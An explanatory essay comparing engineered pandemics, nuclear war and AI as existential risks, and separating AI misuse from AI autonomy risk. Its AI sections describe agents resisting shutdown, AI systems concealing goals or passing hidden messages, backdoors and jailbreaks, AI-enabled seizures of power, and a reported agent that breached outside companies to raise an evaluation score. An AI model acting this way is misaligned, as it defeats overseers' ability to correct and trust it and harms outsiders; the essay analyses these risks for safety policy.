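# Pandemics, nuclear weapons and rogue AI compared as existential risks, and how AI misuse differs from AI autonomy risk

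## The three risks and the outcomes being compared

Engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are the three human-made dangers that researchers most often name as threats to humanity's survival. The best-known comparison of them is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." More than 500 academics and industry leaders signed it, according to *Dan Hendrycks*, TIME's profile of the center's director. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Some signatories had spent their careers on the older dangers, including Alan Robock, a climate scientist who models the effects of nuclear war,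 and Angela Kane, a former United Nations disarmament chief. Critics, including the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, objected that some of those giving the warning had put billions of dollars into AI companies.

Taken literally, the sentence is about priorities. It places the dangers "alongside" one another without ranking them or giving any probabilities. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) went further, with a headline that put the risk of extinction from AI "on Scale with Nuclear War". In the release, Hendrycks said that the public had not thought about pandemics before COVID-19, while countries had managed to cooperate on nuclear risks. He argued that AI needed the same effort, started early. These analogies support preparing for AI risk, but they don't establish whether the three dangers are equally likely or would do equal damage.

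The signatories named an outcome, extinction, for AI but only kinds of event for the other two. Most pandemics and many conceivable nuclear wars would leave the great majority of people alive. Comparing like with like requires choosing one outcome first, then asking how likely each danger is to cause it and what the evidence is. People who have tried this disagree about the ranking, and their estimates differ by factors of ten or more.

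### Existential catastrophe, extinction and global catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as an unrecoverable collapse or lasting disempowerment. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 article *Existential Risks*, which defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, Bostrom classed a conventional world war, and even a Nazi-style Reich that lasted a decade, as "endurable" risks, meaning that humanity could eventually recover from them, not that they would be acceptable.

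Extinction is the death of all humans, or of so many that the species cannot recover. Forecasters need a specific threshold, and the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a world population below 5,000, according to *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts) debated existential risks.

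Extinction is much easier to define than lost potential, but in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives a reason not to simply equate existential catastrophe with extinction. Humanity will die out at some point whatever it does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out too early. A definition limited to extinction would also leave out a world in which people live on under the permanent control of machines. Neither a virus nor a warhead could produce that world, so the choice of definition slightly affects how AI compares with the other two risks.

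A global catastrophe is a very large worldwide loss of life short of extinction. The tournament's organisers set the threshold at more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, or over 800 million people at today's population.

The Black Death ranks very differently under these measures. It killed about 20% of the people then alive, compared with between 1% and 5% for the 1918 influenza, and few events in recorded history killed a larger share of humanity. But the deaths came over a few decades. If they were spread evenly over twenty years, about 5% of humanity would have died in any five-year span. That is half of what the tournament required, so a forecaster who applied the rule strictly might not count the Black Death as a catastrophe. It falls even further short of Bostrom's test, because the population recovered.

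### What each danger consists of

A natural pandemic starts when a pathogen that evolved without human design spreads among people who have little immunity to it. It kills people directly through infection, and indirectly when too many are ill at once to run hospitals or move food. Natural pandemics do occur, but researchers think it very unlikely that one could cause human extinction by itself, because the disease would have to reach nearly everyone, including people in isolated settlements, and kill nearly everyone it reached.

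An engineered pathogen is a disease agent that people have deliberately altered or built. Those people might work for a state weapons programme or belong to a small group, and they might equally be scientists with no hostile purpose whose work escapes from a laboratory. It would kill in the same ways as a natural disease. The worry is that a designer could aim for a combination of properties that evolution has had no reason to produce. An international treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, bans such weapons, but major states ran large programmes in the past, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to weaponise anthrax. The methods for altering pathogens exist today. A pathogen that could kill most of humanity does not, as far as anyone has shown in public. Some feared organisms are further off: Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports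 that a commission of *The Lancet*, the medical journal, left "mirror life" out of its ranking of 17 health threats because nobody has yet made it. (Mirror life would consist of organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known living things, and immune systems might fail to recognise them.)

Nuclear war would begin with a decision by the leaders of one of nine states, perhaps a deliberate one or perhaps one made in a crisis on bad information. The weapons kill at first by blast, fire and radiation. Far more people could die afterwards from nuclear winter, years of cold and failed harvests caused by smoke from burning cities high in the atmosphere, though climate modellers disagree about how much smoke would get there. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimated that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. According to SIPRI's *Increasing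 focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), armed forces had 4,012 of these deployed with missiles and aircraft, and kept between 2,100 and 2,200 on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. New START, the treaty that limited the strategic forces of those two countries, expired in February 2026. The world total has fallen for decades as Russia and the United States dismantled old warheads, but SIPRI expects it to start rising again.

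AI poses two different risks, depending on who or what would do the killing. AI misuse risk is the risk that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. AI autonomy risk, also called rogue AI, misalignment risk or loss of control, is the risk that an AI system pursues harmful goals nobody gave it. Researchers commonly separate the two. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed scientific assessment, puts its chapters on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by the head of the AI company Anthropic, also treats autonomy separately from misuse by small actors. Researchers still dispute exactly where the line runs.

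AI misuse kills through some other weapon that the AI helps with, most often a biological or digital one, so a good part of AI misuse risk is the risk of an engineered pandemic. People with bad intentions and AI systems both exist already, but it is harder to say how much the systems add to what such people could do without them.

An autonomous AI would have no fixed method either. The concern is a system that is better than people at planning and strategy and has different goals. It might treat human oversight as an obstacle and get around it by any available means. People could then die because the system was indifferent to their survival, or survive without the power to change course. According to AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a third-party digest of the international assessment, experts judged as of February 2026 that existing systems lacked the capabilities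 for a full loss of control but were improving in the relevant areas. AI systems have become considerably more capable since then.

The 2023 statement covered both kinds of AI risk with the phrase "extinction from AI", but its sponsors leaned towards autonomy. In the press release, Hendrycks put malicious use among the "immediate" risks and kept the threat to human existence for future AI systems. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* listed weaponisation and cyberattacks as further risks beside extinction. By contrast, the Lancet commission, in October 2026, gave the label "extinction potential" to only two threats: nuclear conflict with the famine that would follow, and malicious AI, including the use of AI to create new bioweapons. Its ranking therefore places engineered pandemics under AI, while naturally occurring pandemics are in a lower tier with 14 other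 threats, such as air pollution and smoking. None of the 17 entries is an AI system acting on goals of its own. Two experts can therefore both rank "AI" first and mean almost entirely different events.

### How to read a risk figure

Every risk figure refers to an outcome and a deadline, and often to a condition as well. "A 1% risk from nuclear war" could mean the chance of a war, of a war that kills a tenth of humanity, or of one that kills everybody. The deadline could be 2030 or 2100. The figure could also be the chance that these deaths happen at all, or the chance that they happen *if* a large war breaks out. The conditional chance is always at least as high as the overall chance, and usually much higher. Multiplying it by the probability of a large war gives the overall chance.

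News coverage of the Lancet commission shows what goes wrong when a part is missing. The title of Euronews' *Malicious use of AI may end humanity by 2100, study says* (2026) gives an outcome and a deadline but no probability, which the commission thought was low. The headline of 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026) translates as "The Lancet warns: AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity", but the numbers in the article are estimates of health lost by 2100, not of likelihood. They are given in disability-adjusted life-years, each a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The estimate is about 10.4 billion for malicious AI and about 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. The nuclear estimate corresponds to some 133 million deaths, less than 2% of humanity, so it cannot describe the extinction that put nuclear conflict in the top tier. According to 凤凰网,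 the commission chose this measure to show where action would achieve most, not to describe the worst case.

Deadlines cause a more mechanical difficulty, because some authors give a risk per year and others a risk per century. Suppose an event has probability *p* in any one year. The chance of getting through that year without it is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through a hundred such years in a row is (1 − *p*)^100. The probability that the event happens at least once in the century is whatever remains:

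1 − (1 − *p*)^100

An annual risk of 1% thus becomes a risk of about 63% over a century. Multiplying 1% by 100 would wrongly make the event certain, when the chance of escaping it is better than one in three. The calculation also works in reverse. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the forecasting tournament, converts each forecast for 2023 to 2100 into an annual rate by taking the 78th root of the chance of survival and subtracting the result from 1.

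Both calculations assume that the risk is the same every year. This assumption is acceptable for natural pandemics, but it fits nuclear war less well, because the danger rises in a crisis and falls afterwards. It hardly fits autonomous AI. If the danger depends on systems that nobody has built yet, the risk could be close to zero until they arrive and very high for the next few years, so an average over the century would misrepresent the risk in both periods.

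The three risks differ in the evidence available for estimating an annual rate. Records of pandemics go back centuries, and those of nuclear weapons start in 1945 and include two bombed cities and a number of false alarms. Researchers can use these records to work out a base rate, meaning how often something has happened in the past, as a starting estimate. No AI system has ever taken control from humanity, so autonomy risk has no base rate, and people rely on theoretical argument, forecasts and experiments with present systems. The contrast is weaker for extinction, because no pandemic or war has caused that either, and estimating the chance of extinction from smaller disasters also takes models and judgement. In one respect, AI is easier to study than nuclear war, because researchers can put an AI system into a staged situation as often as they like and watch what it does.

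## Where AI misuse ends and AI autonomy begins

Most attempts to separate AI misuse from AI autonomy start with intention. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020) classifies a bad outcome as misuse if the people involved wanted it, misalignment if the AI wanted it, and an accident if nobody in power wanted it. Intention is enough to classify the easy cases, but it leaves out what the AI system did and whether people could still intervene. Both matter now that AI systems can work for hours without a person directing each step. A fuller test covers who chose the harmful goal, who carried it out, and whether anyone could have stopped it.

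Harm involving AI counts as misuse if a person chose the harm, and as autonomy if the system steered towards it without anyone choosing it. A system can have a goal in this sense without consciousness or anything like human desire. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a safety plan from Google DeepMind, describes a misaligned AI as one that "knowingly" causes harm its developer didn't intend, but it uses that word broadly enough to include even an "instinctive" bias that the system picked up in training.

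Who carries out the harm affects where safeguards can work. A person who gets advice from an AI but does the work themselves still has to buy materials, find somewhere to work and avoid the police. An AI agent, a system that takes actions itself, such as running programs or sending messages, can replace much of that person's skill and patience.

Whether the harm can be stopped is a separate question from whose goal the AI is pursuing, although people often merge the two and use "loss of control" as another name for autonomy risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the government-backed assessment, defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". This definition does not depend on intention, so an AI system could escape human control while pursuing a goal that a human gave it, which would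 be both misuse and loss of control.

### How researchers have divided the risks

Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) that most analysts sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. They objected that both categories focus on the last link in a chain of causes, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. They added a third category, structural risk, in which incentives and competition lead well-meaning, competent people to take risks. By their test, a risk is structural if changing one person's behaviour would make little difference. Punishing culprits and training better engineers would therefore do little to reduce it.

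Their main example is nuclear war. Nuclear deterrence depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made submarines and mobile missiles easier to find, a state might fear losing its weapons and feel pressure to fire first in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI system. AI would still have made the war more likely, even though nobody misused it and no AI system malfunctioned.

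This scheme had no separate category for an AI with harmful goals of its own. Harm from such an AI would have counted as an accident, like harm from a self-driving car that misreads the road. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) added a separate category. It lists malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs, and matches them to intentional, structural, accidental and internal causes respectively. An organisational risk is a catastrophic accident that results from an organisation's poor safety practices. A rogue AI goes wrong because of something inside the system. It might have learned to maximise a measurable stand-in for what its designers wanted (proxy gaming), or its goals might have changed over time (goal drift).

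Shah and colleagues divide AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, according to the kind of remedy each needs. The adversary is the user in misuse and the AI in misalignment, while a mistake has no adversary. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it didn't know the line needed maintenance. They expect ordinary safety engineering to deal with most mistakes, and consider severe harm from them much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. Their categories distinguish an AI that errs from one that works against its developers, whereas the word "accident" had covered both.

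The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly returns to the older scheme. Its malfunctions group is rather coarse for comparing extinction risks, since it includes both chatbots that invent facts and AIs that escape human control. A third group, systemic risks, covers effects on jobs and human autonomy.

All four schemes have a category for people who do harm with AI, but these categories fit badly when the person built the AI or uses it to take power. Shah and colleagues define misuse as harm that a user causes *against the developer's intent*. This excludes a developer who wanted the harm and a government that built its own AI to crush its opponents. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and don't cover everything. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the field, places the concentration of power under systemic risks, alongside mass unemployment, rather than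 under misuse, even though a person who uses AI to take over a country clearly chose that goal.

### Five cases

The table applies the test to five hypothetical cases.

| Case | Which person chose the harm? | Who carried it out? | Could anyone have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A terrorist asks a chatbot for help with a weapon | The terrorist | The terrorist, with advice from the AI | Yes: the AI company, suppliers or the police |
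| A ruler uses obedient AI to seize power | The ruler | Mostly AI systems | The ruler, and perhaps nobody else |
| A user tells an agent to cause harm and leaves it running | The user | The agent | The user at first, later perhaps nobody |
| An agent harms outsiders to finish a legitimate task | Nobody | The agent | Yes, if somebody is watching |
| An AI system conceals a goal of its own | Nobody | The AI system | Only people who discover the goal in time |

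A terrorist using a chatbot is the clearest case of misuse. The AI supplies knowledge and a person does everything else, so the danger depends on uplift, which is how much better the attacker does with the AI than with existing tools. If AI-controlled robots could do the practical work too, other people would have fewer chances to notice the plan or refuse to help.

**A ruler with obedient AI.** Past rulers needed soldiers, police officers and clerks, any of whom could refuse an order, leak a plan or desert. AI systems that did those jobs and always obeyed would remove this check. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make a related argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that would do virtually all intellectual work much better than people. They argue that if an AGI with the wrong goals could overpower humanity, an equally capable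 AGI that was *aligned*, meaning that it tried to do what its operators wanted, could do so on their orders. The operators could take control covertly, or manipulate a population into accepting them as leaders.

The person who directs an AI takeover doesn't have to hold office at the start. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that an AI's designers are skilled at changing its behaviour and could retrain a safe system to serve themselves. A government could also force them to do it. Current chatbots refuse some harmful requests even from their own designers, but that protection lasts only as long as the designers choose to keep it or someone else tightly controls the designers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that preventing such a takeover for some years wouldn't end the danger, because the technology, the institutions and the people in charge would all change.

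A permanent seizure of power could be an existential catastrophe even if it killed few people. The likelihood of one depends heavily on whether one group gets far ahead, and the argument is strongest if that group has a near-monopoly on the most capable AI. Several groups with similar systems might hold one another in check, although any of them could also try to take over.

When a user tells an AI agent to cause harm, the case begins as misuse because the user chose the goal. But the agent may also resist being switched off, even if the user never asked it to. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to seek resources and avoid being switched off because both are useful for almost any goal, an idea known as instrumental convergence. One way to classify the case is to ask what would happen if the user later changed their mind and told the agent to stop. The whole episode is misuse if the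 agent would stop, but if it would carry on, the inability to stop it is an AI autonomy problem, even though a human chose the crime.

**The agent that cuts corners.** An agent with a legitimate task might damage somebody else's property because that is the quickest way to finish. The person who assigned the task intended no harm, but the AI chose a harmful means. For Shah and colleagues, the system is misaligned if its training gave it enough information to recognise that the developer would object, but it made a mistake if it did not know it was doing damage. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which happened. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported a real case in which an AI breached outside companies, including Modal Labs, in an attempt to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Such an agent is not trying to overthrow anyone,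 but it has treated other people's security as an obstacle, and a more capable system could do the same with more at stake.

**The concealed goal.** An AI system that hides a goal it acquired in training is the purest form of autonomy risk. People may be able to shut it down but see no reason to. Shah and colleagues describe a mild version, in which an AI gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny even though it has the information to tell that they are wrong. If a hostile engineer had instead planted the goal during training as a *backdoor*, a hidden trigger that makes the system behave differently, the case would count as misuse, even though the AI would act in exactly the same way.

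### The argument for dropping the distinction

Richard Ngo's talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, which draws on research he did at OpenAI and which he offered as a provocation, starts from that similarity. Ngo argues that when AI is a tool, it makes sense to ask whether a person misused it. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to act autonomously. What follows will look much the same as if the AI had started by itself, "except for the very first bit". He doubts that this first step is the best basis for dividing up the risks.

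Ngo supports this with pairs of similar technical problems. Developers who fear misalignment want to monitor what an AI does, and those who fear misuse want to monitor what users do with it, so both need many of the same tools. Detecting an AI that will later abandon its good behaviour resembles detecting a backdoor, because in both cases some input causes a drastic change in behaviour. Misaligned AI systems might also pass each other hidden messages that trigger bad behaviour. A *jailbreak*, an input written to get an AI past its safeguards, works similarly, but a human usually writes it.

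He also argues that the size and position of the actor matter more for policy. A terrorist group with a biological weapon and a state with one are both cases of misuse, but they can call for opposite measures. Keeping AI models private might hinder the terrorists, but it wouldn't stop a state that has its own models, and it could deprive other people of AI they need for defence. A misaligned AI is likewise a different problem on a single rented server, inside a major AI company or throughout an army. Ngo would replace both labels with the *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AI systems trying to grab power illegitimately. He says people opposing such a coalition usually don't need to know whether the humans or the AI systems are in charge.

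Other critics think the usual labels leave out ordinary selfishness. *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* argues that "accident" suggests an unforeseeable event and "misuse" a supervillain, but almost nobody wants to destroy the world, and many people would accept some risk of it for a large personal benefit. Grace describes a future in which AI gives some people what they want by using up resources that belong to others or to later generations. Nobody intends the harm, and the AI works as designed. The three-part test handles this case poorly because its first question assumes that a person or system chose a harmful goal, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural category fits better.

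### Why the remedies still differ

Many remedies for misuse apply to the "very first bit" that Ngo sets aside. A company can refuse a dangerous request, close an account, or offer its most capable system only to customers it has checked. Police can arrest people who plan an attack, and the prospect of prison deters some people from planning one. All of these measures depend on there being a human with bad intentions. An AI system with a harmful goal of its own would be just as dangerous in a hospital laboratory with a spotless record, which would pass every check on users.

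Remedies for autonomy risk act on the AI system and the process that produces it. Shah and colleagues describe two lines of defence. Developers first try to train a system that has no harmful goals, using other AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. They then assume that the training may have failed, so they limit the system's access and monitor it closely, as a company might do with an employee it can't trust. Training that only made a system follow instructions faithfully would not stop a malicious user.

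Testing for misuse also differs from testing for autonomy risk. To check for misuse, DeepMind's staff try to misuse the model without doing real harm. If they can't, even with inside knowledge of the safeguards, an outsider probably can't either, though a determined attacker may put in more effort. This reasoning is much weaker for an AI that conceals a goal, because it might behave well only during tests. Researchers need evidence from inside the system, or from situations it can't distinguish from real use.

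Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, divides the work in much the same way. He writes that people's ability to misuse an AI for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. Keeping control of the AI depends on how carefully developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Slower development mainly helps with loss of control, because it gives researchers time to solve that problem before more capable systems arrive. It also delays any help those systems would give terrorists, but it does nothing about models that people can already use.

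Ngo is right about much of the technical work. DeepMind's plan uses monitoring and access control against both misuse and misalignment. Protecting a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained system, stops criminals from stealing it and makes it harder for the AI to copy itself elsewhere. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung list other measures that should reduce both risks, including less racing between companies or states, independent assessment before release, and clear liability for harm. Ngo is also right that the label "misuse" alone isn't enough to choose a policy. User screening and police work may stop a terrorist, but they are little use against a ruler who owns the AI and commands the police. The distinction is still worth keeping for remedies that differ between the two risks, as long as it comes with a description of who might misuse the AI.

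#### Remedies that help with one risk and worsen the other

A perfectly obedient AI would pose most of its danger through its orders rather than its own goals, because it would not refuse harmful ones. Many safety researchers want AI systems to be *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct their goals after training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung observe that the next person in charge of such a system could turn it to any purpose. They distinguish an AI whose goals match its operators' goals at one moment from an AI that keeps following those goals as they change. The first may become misaligned when the operators change their minds, while the second stays under their control and is therefore more useful for a long and complicated crime.

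An obvious solution is to align AI with everybody's interests, so that it refuses to help one group dominate another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this works in principle, because a system that serves everyone whose interests count has nobody left to harm, but they doubt that it would work in practice. The techniques that instil good goals can also replace them, and a small amount of further training can undo much of the effect of safety training. A superhuman AI that firmly intended to resist misuse would probably succeed, but buyers might not want an assistant that resists them, and a system with mistaken values could resist correction just as firmly.

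The evidence for this trade-off comes mostly from reasoning about a hypothetical AGI and from the known weaknesses of current safety training. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call the matter "necessarily speculative". They also identify work that might avoid the trade-off, such as making AI behaviour more stable when people try to manipulate it. The trade-off is therefore a reason to ask whom an AI will obey and when it will refuse, but it doesn't show that better alignment must lead to tyranny.

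Decisions about access also involve trade-offs. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay that imagines several ways AI could go badly wrong, contrasts measures that increase control with measures that distribute AI widely, and warns that preventing one scenario could make another worse. Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example. It lets independent researchers study the model and prevents a few companies or governments from monopolizing it, but it also lets anyone remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. People who fear terrorists will usually want tighter control than people who fear a dictator, even though both groups are worried about misuse.

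### The distinction in company plans and European rules

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan, by Shah and colleagues, treats misuse and misalignment separately. For misuse, the company relies on its Frontier Safety Framework, a policy that starts with tests of dangerous capabilities. If a model stays below a set threshold, the company can argue that misuse is implausible and that no special safeguards are necessary. If the model crosses the threshold, the framework calls for tighter security and limits on how people can use it. Misalignment has its own programme of training and monitoring. Some cases involve both problems, such as a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights. For these, the plan mostly recommends combining the two sets of measures.

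The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI draws a similar line, though its main headings don't use the words "misuse" and "autonomy". This voluntary code from July 2025 helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign it agree to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The weapons and cyberattack categories mostly concern what people might do with AI. Loss of control concerns people's ability to direct, change or shut down a model, so it could also cover an agent that a malicious user released and could no longer stop.

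Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026 shows how misuse differs from autonomy risk in practice. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the two as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations with beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes. This arrangement addresses misuse by sorting customers according to who they are and what they plan to do. It offers much less protection against a harmful goal in the model itself, because both groups of customers use the same model.

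Such restrictions also hinder honest users. When Anthropic introduced the arrangement in June, it tuned Fable's safeguards to be cautious, sending queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. The company acknowledged in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that these would sometimes include harmless requests, though the safeguards acted in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. According to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the company had cut the biology blocks by about 85% by August to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could be used for both good and harm.

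The other decision was to delay the initial training of Anthropic's next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei says the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, in an essay passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The alignment work addresses autonomy, while the security work addresses both risks, since a thief with the weights could remove the safeguards against misuse. No incident prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei presents this as a small step towards a speed limit on AI systems that build better versions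 of themselves without human guidance.

Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make the risks of AI "very small", and he considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risks that small would take many years of slowdown. The group thinks this would probably require an international agreement, because the United States isn't that far ahead of China. It bases its estimate of many years on autonomy risk, since it doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align an AI more capable than any human.

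## What history shows about pandemics and nuclear war

Researchers studying the risks from pandemics and nuclear weapons can start with historical evidence from humanity's long survival, smaller disasters and near misses, whereas arguments about how long to slow AI development depend on systems that nobody has built.

### The survival record

Humans have lived with disease, volcanoes and asteroids for as long as they have existed. If any of these had a good chance of wiping them out in a given year, it would probably have done so by now. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this thought into a number. They assumed that the yearly rate of natural extinction, *μ*, is constant, which makes the probability of surviving for *t* years

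e^(−*μt*)

They then asked how high *μ* could be before humanity would have been unlikely to survive as long as it has. The genus *Homo*, which includes earlier human species such as *Homo erectus*, is about two million years old. At an extinction rate of 1 in 870,000 a year or higher, it would have had at most about a one in ten chance of lasting that long. The true rate is therefore probably below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century.

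This figure is a ceiling, not an estimate, and it depends on whether one counts the survival of the genus or the species. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, a tenth as long as the genus, so the same reasoning gives a ceiling of 1 in 87,000 a year. A rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year would have made surviving those 200,000 years a one-in-a-million event, so the true rate was almost certainly lower. The species figures are safer to use because most species in the genus died out, even though the genus survived. Fossils suggest that a typical species of human or close human relative lasted between 620,000 and 970,000 years. Our ancestors probably drove some of the other species to extinction.

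The calculation covers only dangers that have stayed the same or declined over that time. Natural pandemics roughly qualify, because pathogens have infected people throughout. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945 and engineered pathogens are newer still, so surviving two million years without them is no evidence that people can survive them.

Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risk, thinks the argument is weaker than it looks even for natural hazards, because old hazards now strike a very different society. The review *Extinction of the human species* also reports this objection. A lethal disease 50,000 years ago could have killed one isolated band and died out with it, leaving nothing for archaeologists to find. The same disease could now spread around the world by air travel, and the cities it reached would depend on strangers for food and power. Civilisation is also only about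 10,000 years old, so most of the survival record is not evidence of whether it could withstand a natural disaster.

Baum's point is stronger for collapse than for extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year now, modern conditions would have to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on their most cautious bound, and by 870 on their most optimistic one. Air travel might account for some of that increase, but vaccines and hospitals reduce the risk. It would also be odd to call the risk natural if modern life had increased it that much.

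### The worst epidemics

Historians still disagree about how many people the 1918 influenza killed. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, put the toll at about 50 million and warned that the real number could be twice that, because so many places kept poor records or none. Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget (2018), in *Reassessing the global mortality burden of the 1918 influenza pandemic*, estimated 17.4 million from death records in 13 countries and British India. They adjusted for the war and for underlying trends in mortality, and found totals above 25 million unrealistic. Even 100 million deaths would be only about 5% of the people then alive, half the 10% that the 2022 forecasting tournament required for a global catastrophe.

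COVID-19 killed a much smaller share of humanity. WHO's *World Health Statistics 2026* (2026) estimates 22.1 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected from earlier trends) from 2020 to 2023, a little under 0.3% of the world's population. The estimate is about three times the 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths that countries reported.

The epidemics that followed the arrival of Europeans in the Americas were far worse than either. *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying* (Koch, Brierley and colleagues, 2019) combined 119 published regional estimates and concluded that about 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492. By 1600 around 6 million remained, a loss of 90%. If the world then held about 500 million people, more than a tenth of humanity died, but over a century rather than the tournament's five years.

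Several diseases contributed to these deaths. Smallpox killed an estimated 30% to 50% of the population of Mexico in 1520, and measles, influenza, typhus and other infections followed. Koch and colleagues point out that at least eight major diseases reached people with no previous exposure to them. If each had killed 30% of the remaining population, 0.7^8, or about 6%, would have survived. War, slavery and hunger killed many more people and made the diseases deadlier. The sick could not bring in a harvest or nurse one another.

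These epidemics came closer to emptying a continent than any others in recorded history, and they are evidence for both sides of the argument about extinction. They show that repeated waves of disease can kill nine people in ten when a society is breaking down. But they lasted a century, struck people who knew nothing of quarantine for these infections and were being conquered at the same time, and still left millions of survivors. Across all species, infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the known extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to *Extinction of the human species*.

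### Biological weapons and laboratory escapes

The record of natural disease doesn't cover diseases that people might spread on purpose. States have made the greatest efforts to develop biological weapons. The United States gave up its offensive biological programme in 1969 and 1970, and the Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but without any inspections. *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* reports that Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had kept an offensive programme going ever since the treaty began. The Soviet government was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the states that formally look after it.

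Biological weapons have been used less often than they have been prepared. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds few recorded cases of use since the Biological Weapons Convention, and several of those remain allegations, including the claim that Rhodesia used biological weapons in the late 1970s. Norms may explain part of this restraint, and self-interest probably explains some of it too, since a contagious weapon can spread back to the country that released it.

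The most determined private group was the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Its sarin attack on the Tokyo underground on 20 March 1995 killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* (2016). Sarin is a chemical nerve agent and cannot spread from person to person. The cult had also tried to make and release biological weapons, but failed. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* notes that these failures have received much less attention than the sarin attack, though they are key evidence about bioterrorism.

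*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of the cult's failures, drawing on interviews with senior members, some of them on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, thought success depended heavily on practical skill. He said a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (Global Security Newswire, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief* that repeated failure did not deter the cult from trying again.

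Bleek counts only one other known private effort of this kind, the anthrax letters sent to American news organisations and politicians in 2001, which killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, though some experts found the evidence incomplete. Anthrax barely spreads between people, so even a skilled sender could not have started a pandemic with it.

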